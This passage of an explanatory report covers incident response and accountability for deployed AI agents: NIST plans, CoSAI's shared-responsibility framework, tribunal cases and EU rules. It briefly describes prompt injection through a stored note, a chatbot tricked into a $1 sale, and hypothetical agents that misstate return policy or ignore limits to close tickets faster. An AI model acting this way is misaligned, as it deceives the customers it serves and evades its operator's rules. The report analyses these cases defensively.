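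Lawmakers have proposed shorter deadlines and outside investigations. The Vanguard USA reports that a US Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that a separate bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, but its findings could include the root causes that most disclosures omit.

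### NIST's plan to revise its guide

The workshop where Saul spoke was held on 14 May 2026 and drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. MeriTalk quotes the report's warning that conventional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

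NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The division follows *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which was presented at the workshop and described one stream of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction of AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) likewise placed incidents in which AI is the victim or target within the scope of the existing guide.

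The retailer's incident falls under Part A because an attacker caused it. If the agent had ignored the 30-day limit to close tickets faster, the incident would fall under Part B. Part B is less certain than Part A, even though it covers the cases where conventional guidance helps least.

Workshop participants also wanted records of an agent's reasoning, common formats for incident reports, and exercises in which teams practise responding to agent failures. Model providers, resellers and cloud hosts may hold the evidence or be the only ones who can make a repair, so participants recommended that contracts cover notification and access to evidence. NIST is also considering updating its guides on log management and information sharing, but has set no deadlines for any of this work. The report records participants' views and does not test whether their recommendations shorten incidents or reduce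 harm.

Incident response applies to deployed AI systems with three changes. Teams have to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions everywhere, rely more on records than on reproducing the fault, and tighten the limits around the model before restoring it. Restoring a clean backup is not a complete remedy, because the backup contains the same weakness. These changes would matter less if models became consistent enough for investigators to reproduce faults, or if developers could dependably repair the behaviour that caused an incident. If realistic exercises showed that agents regularly did serious harm before even automatic shutdowns took effect, organisations would have to restrict agents to actions that staff can reverse.

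## Who is accountable when AI is run as infrastructure

A team responding to an incident can withdraw the support agent's refund permission before anyone knows what went wrong. Afterwards, someone has to compensate customers, repair the fault and pay for both. The model, the machines and the refund rules may belong to three companies, and each can blame the others. Cloud providers and their customers faced the same problem earlier, and they deal with it by agreeing in advance who is responsible for each part.

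### The cloud's shared responsibility model

A company with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it. According to Microsoft, when a company rents cloud services instead, some of those responsibilities pass to the host, and how many depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and looks after the operating system and programs. With platform as a service (PaaS), the host runs those machines and supplies tools for building applications. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished program, such as web-based email, and mainly controls its accounts, settings and data. If someone at a retailer makes a folder of customer records public by mistake, the retailer is responsible for the leak, not the host.

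Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends the idea to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that connects to it, and the way people use it. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for operating the whole application, including its safety systems and managing model versions. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration.

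A shared duty is easy to dispute after a failure. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, therefore proposes that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) uses five layers, which include the deployer's own legal and business duties and the companies that train models. Its main example is a prompt injection attack that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data:

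- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The host is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart.
- The application's developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could read, and having an incident plan.

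An investigator can then ask which layers' controls failed and who has to repair them. But CoSAI does not follow its own rule consistently. Its table of service types marks many of the customer's duties as "shared". CoSAI also grades agents by autonomy, and at the two highest grades the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for what the agent does. The support agent probably belongs in the lower of those two grades, because it issues small refunds without review and people handle only the exceptions. If the retailer bought its harness from another company, the retailer and that company would share accountability for the refunds.

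### Duties for the support agent

The next table shows who is responsible for the main duties for the support agent and for a similar agent on an employee's laptop. The retailer is the deployer. In the second column, the provider is the developer that published the weights, and its only relationship with the retailer may be a licence.

| Duty | Calling a provider's model | Own cloud account | Employee's machine |
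|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the buildings and hardware that run the model | Provider, with its own host | Host | Provider, with its own host |
| Protect the weights and patch the serving stack | Provider | Deployer | Provider |
| Patch the harness | Deployer | Deployer | The agent's maker issues fixes and the deployer installs them |
| Limit what the agent can reach and spend | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
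| Test the model and document its weaknesses | Provider | Provider before release, deployer before use | Provider |
| Test the whole agent with its real tools and data | Deployer | Deployer | No clear holder |
| Keep records and hand them over after an incident | Deployer, and the provider as far as the contract requires | Deployer, and the host as far as the contract requires | No clear holder |
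| Check decisions for errors and unfairness | Deployer, if it names someone | Deployer, if it names someone | No clear holder |
| Check that a model update has not changed the agent's behaviour | No clear holder without a contract | Deployer, which decides when to update | No clear holder |
| Correct harmful behaviour in a model that nobody has compromised | No clear holder | No clear holder | No clear holder |

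The last row is the hardest to fill. Suppose the support agent, with no attacker involved, starts telling customers that they cannot return opened goods, because this closes tickets quickly. The host's machines work, the retailer's instructions state the correct policy, and the provider's documentation warns that the model can make mistakes, so all three have met their responsibilities in the table. Correcting the behaviour would mean retraining the model, but the shared responsibility model does not oblige the provider to do this. A retailer using downloaded weights could retrain the model itself, but it may lack the skill or the money.

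An overnight update causes a different problem, because the retailer may not know that anything has changed. Suppose a new model version raises the share of tickets that end in a wrongful refund from 1% to 3%. At 1,000 tickets a day and $34 a refund, the extra loss is $680 a day. Staff need to check about 290 random tickets for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 50 tickets a day, that takes almost six days, during which the retailer loses about $4,000 in extra refunds.

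The retailer can use its contract to close this gap. It could ask for a dated model version that the provider will not alter, 30 days' notice before the provider withdraws that version, and access to the replacement during the notice period. The team could then run its regression tests before the change reaches customers. A small retailer may be unable to negotiate these terms, but it can still check which providers include them as standard.

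### What the infrastructure frame brings

Running AI as infrastructure means managing the support agent with the routines that organisations already use for services they depend on, such as payment systems and databases. After the overnight update, with an inventory, the retailer could see that its exchanges agent uses the same model and needs the same check. A named owner could suspend refunds without calling a meeting. Change control, which means recording and approving every change before it takes effect, would let the team rule out its own changes within minutes. If staff had practised running the support desk on their own, they could stop the agent on a busy day.

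Audits provide outside evidence that such routines exist. CoSAI advises customers to ask a host for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether security controls worked over a period of months. A model provider should supply adversarial test results, bias evaluations, and documentation of the model and its training data. For agents as autonomous as the support agent, the evidence includes regular permission reviews and a test of the shutdown mechanism every month or after each deployment.

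CoSAI says its framework does not define consequences for failure, and leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy. A contract can make a duty enforceable, but it may also limit how much a party owes for failing to meet it. Suppose the retailer pays its model provider $500 a month, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, or $6,000. If a faulty update made the agent promise refunds to 2,000 customers, and the retailer had to pay each of them $34, it would owe $68,000. Even if the provider accepted full blame, the retailer would bear the remaining $62,000.

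The best argument for treating AI as infrastructure is that most of what this requires already exists. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the task is mainly to make existing duties, now scattered across sectors and roles, work along the whole supply chain, rather than to invent accountability for agents. It is less certain how much this approach helps in practice. CoSAI lists quicker vendor responses and less finger-pointing among the benefits, but gives no measurements of either.

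### Secure systems that still cause harm

An AI system can pass every security check and still treat people badly. Suppose the retailer sends its support agent 500 pairs of messages about the same damaged kettle, with one message in each pair written in fluent English and the other containing a language learner's mistakes. The agent grants refunds for 460 of the fluent messages and 410 of the others. No one has attacked the agent, every credential is valid and the logs are complete. A security audit would find nothing wrong because it does not compare refund decisions.

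*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* identifies three expectations for agents under European law: accountability that an organisation can demonstrate, transparency about how the system works, and protection against unjustified or discriminatory outcomes. Inventories, logs and audits help with the first two but much less with the third, because a decision can be fully recorded and still be unfair.

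Supporters of the infrastructure frame can reply that an organisation can add such tests, and CoSAI already includes bias evaluations in the evidence it expects from model providers. But a provider evaluates its model without the retailer's instructions, refund policy or customers, and unfairness can arise from any of these. So the retailer has to run the paired test on its own agent and assign it to someone who understands refunds. That person may work in customer service and have no part in the security programme.

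If the retailer runs AI entirely through its security department, it may therefore track only the problems that department knows how to measure. The department assigns an incident number and an owner to a wrongful refund that follows a stolen password, but it may assign neither to a wrongful refusal with no attacker involved, even though the refusal costs the customer the same $34.

### The problem of many hands

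The division into layers can also leave no one clearly responsible. In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability. One is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose decision caused the harm. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the essay.

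The problem of many hands arises at several levels. In a software company, no one person makes all the decisions, and different groups write different parts. Programs from different companies also depend on each other, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that the same problem arises within machine learning. A developer may build on a model that someone else trained, on data that a third party selected, for a purpose that neither of them had in mind. The support agent already has all these layers before the retailer writes its first instruction.

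*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 organisations involved in AI, or 4,520 after removing those that appeared rarely. The study started from 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships between companies from more than 13,000 public documents. The map covers the whole industry, so it does not show how many organisations contribute to one deployed agent. It also leaves out private deals, and its coverage is best around the large developers where the search began.

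The other barriers also apply to AI. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they predicted, even if a careless choice caused it. Similarly, if the support agent's maker says the agent decides 98% of tickets correctly, 20 wrong decisions a day look normal. A customer can't tell from the rate whether someone could have prevented the mistake in her case.

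Agents may make the problem worse, as the five-country guidance also warns. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no company in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works or controls it from end to end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible, and finds that current designs make responsibility neither clear nor enforceable.

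*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) challenges the infrastructure frame most directly. It argues that harm from agents can arise over many steps, through stored memory and third-party add-ons, so audits of single components cannot reconstruct it. The retailer's false note about returns is an example. An auditor who examined each component separately could have passed all three, because the gateway accepted a valid message, the note store saved a permitted note, and the payment service paid refunds below the limit.

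This is a strong objection to auditing components one at a time, but it does not refute the whole framing. If the retailer gives each ticket an identifier and records it in every log, an investigator can trace the false note from the message to the refunds. The objection is stronger when the run crosses company boundaries, because the retailer can then trace it only as far as its contracts give it access to other companies' logs.

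Cooper and colleagues also think tracing such harms is a technical problem that people can solve. To solve it, an organisation has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. If the agent refuses a refund, for example, the retailer might make its head of customer service accountable to the customer for the decision, with a duty to explain it and have a person review it within five days. The customer would not need to know which of the companies behind the agent had made the mistake.

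### What courts and tribunals have decided

Tribunals have so far shown little sympathy for companies that blame their chatbots. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

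The retailer would be in much the same position if its agent wrongly promised a refund. However, *Moffatt* is well known but weak authority, because it was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims and does not bind courts. The case also concerned an honest customer who relied on a plausible statement, so it does not mean that a company must honour whatever someone tricks its chatbot into saying. CoSAI cites an example of such a trick, in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

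A German court reached a similar decision in June 2026 about the AI summaries in Google's search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Schneier compares the dispute with the older distinction between a telephone company, which is not liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them. Google both built and deployed the model, so the case does not settle how a separate provider and deployer should divide liability.

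The company that made the AI product can also face claims. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a company's chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. The company argued that product liability does not apply because a chatbot is a service. The court disagreed, citing alleged design defects such as the lack of an age check, and let the case proceed. The decision did not establish that the product caused the death.

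These cases suggest that injured people can pursue the company they dealt with, without first working out which layer failed. That protects customers from the problem of many hands, but the company must then recover its costs from its suppliers, if its contracts allow this. Companies can also buy insurance, which pays for the harm but does not fix the agent. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London began offering policies in May 2025 that cover court claims over failures of AI products.

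### Which rules bind whom

The EU AI Act divides duties along the supply chain, much as the shared responsibility model does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three roles under the Act: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. The Act defines a system's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The retailer could therefore be both provider and deployer of its support agent, even though another company made the model.

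Articles 15 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. A system that decides whether to refund a kettle is very unlikely to qualify. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for providers, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

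The EU has postponed both articles. The National Law Review reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

A deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that under Article 25(2), as amended, anyone who modifies a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with them. If the retailer bought a finished support agent and adapted it to rank job applicants, the retailer itself would have to meet Article 15. This could work badly if the retailer cannot inspect the model. *Regulating AI Agents* also warns that risk management suffers when responsibility falls on someone without practical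 control, as has happened where software providers shifted responsibility onto their users.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and binds mainly their manufacturers. The retailer does not sell its support agent, so the Act would apply to products it buys, such as a commercial gateway or a coding agent that runs on laptops. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. One is to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with language models' susceptibility to prompt injection. Regulators will have to decide whether limits around the model are enough to meet this duty.

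The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and EN 304 223, the standard that the European standards body ETSI based on it, come closest to filling the gap that an overnight update leaves, but both are voluntary. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help operators assess changes, for example by offering early access and a choice of versions. The retailer could make these provisions binding on its provider by copying them into their contract.

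| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover the support agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Law on misleading statements, as in *Moffatt* | Deployers, now | Yes, wherever such law applies |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, now | Yes, if the retailer serves customers in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Very unlikely |
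| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, from the same dates | Very unlikely |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, now | No, but it may cover the provider's model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers, in stages | No, but it may cover software the retailer buys |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract includes them | Yes, if the retailer adopts them |

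The rules written specifically for AI mostly don't cover the support agent. Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Audits of large developers, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, wouldn't cover the agent either, because an auditor at the model provider would not see the retailer's refund rules. Accountability for an agent like this one depends mostly on general law and contracts.

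Lawmakers may extend liability further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the systems. They argue this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Such a law would still have to divide liability between maker and user. Punishing both equally could penalise a careful deployer for a fault only the maker could have fixed.

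### Cloud hosts as points of oversight

Governments could also work through the cloud companies that own the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. They would secure models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify that customers follow the rules, and cut off those who do not.

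The proposal relies largely on information that hosts already collect for billing and maintenance. The number of processors a customer rents and how heavily the customer uses them can indicate how much computing the customer has used and whether it was for training a model or running one. The host cannot tell from this information which data the customer trained on or whether the customer carried out a safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data.

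The scheme is designed for the largest systems. Its main example, US Executive Order 14110, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The support agent is far below that scale. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations for each token it processes. If each of 1,000 daily tickets took four passes of 3,000 tokens, the agent would need about 160,000 years to use 10²⁶ operations. The proposal also doesn't cover services that only sell access to a finished model.

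Hosts could still help when a deployed agent harms someone outside the company that runs it. Suppose an agent on a rented server breaks into a courier's systems. The courier sees only a network address that belongs to the host. The host's customer records would identify who rented the server, so the courier would not have to wait for the agent's operator to come forward. In publicly known cases, that has often taken months. The host could also shut the server down, and Heim and colleagues mention that this power could be used to disable a system that spreads like a computer worm.

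Privacy is a serious objection to a reporting scheme because governments could use it to obtain information about foreign companies, which would give customers abroad reason to worry. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They propose that hosts report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would reduce what governments receive, but hosts would still have to examine their customers' activity to find those grounds.

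The scheme could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. Large hosts can afford the cost of verification more easily than small ones. Some hosts also build AI models or have close financial ties to companies that do, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. These hosts would have a reason to overlook their partners' violations, and they would be able to cut off customers that are also competitors. Heim and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny of such partnerships, an appeals process, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the hosts themselves.

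Customers might also evade oversight by splitting work between hosts or moving it to countries with weaker rules. The largest training runs are difficult to split. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten hosts to stay below a threshold set just above today's models. But a company can easily split up deployed agents by running many small copies in different places. A host can measure how much computing the support agent uses but cannot tell whether it refused the right customer. Oversight through hosts therefore suits large training runs and investigations after an attack better than everyday supervision of agents.

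The cloud model of shared responsibility applies to deployed AI systems with changes. Contracts have to assign the duties that the model leaves open, especially checks after an AI model is updated and access to records held by other companies. Someone outside the security team also has to test the system's decisions for errors and unfairness. No contract can yet guarantee that a provider will correct harmful behaviour in its AI model, so the deployer has to limit the harm and remain accountable to the customer. The deployer would bear less of this burden if courts or legislators made providers pay for faults that only they could repair. If investigators regularly failed to trace harm even with complete records from every company involved, dividing duties by component would not be enough, and the law would have to make one party accountable for the whole system.
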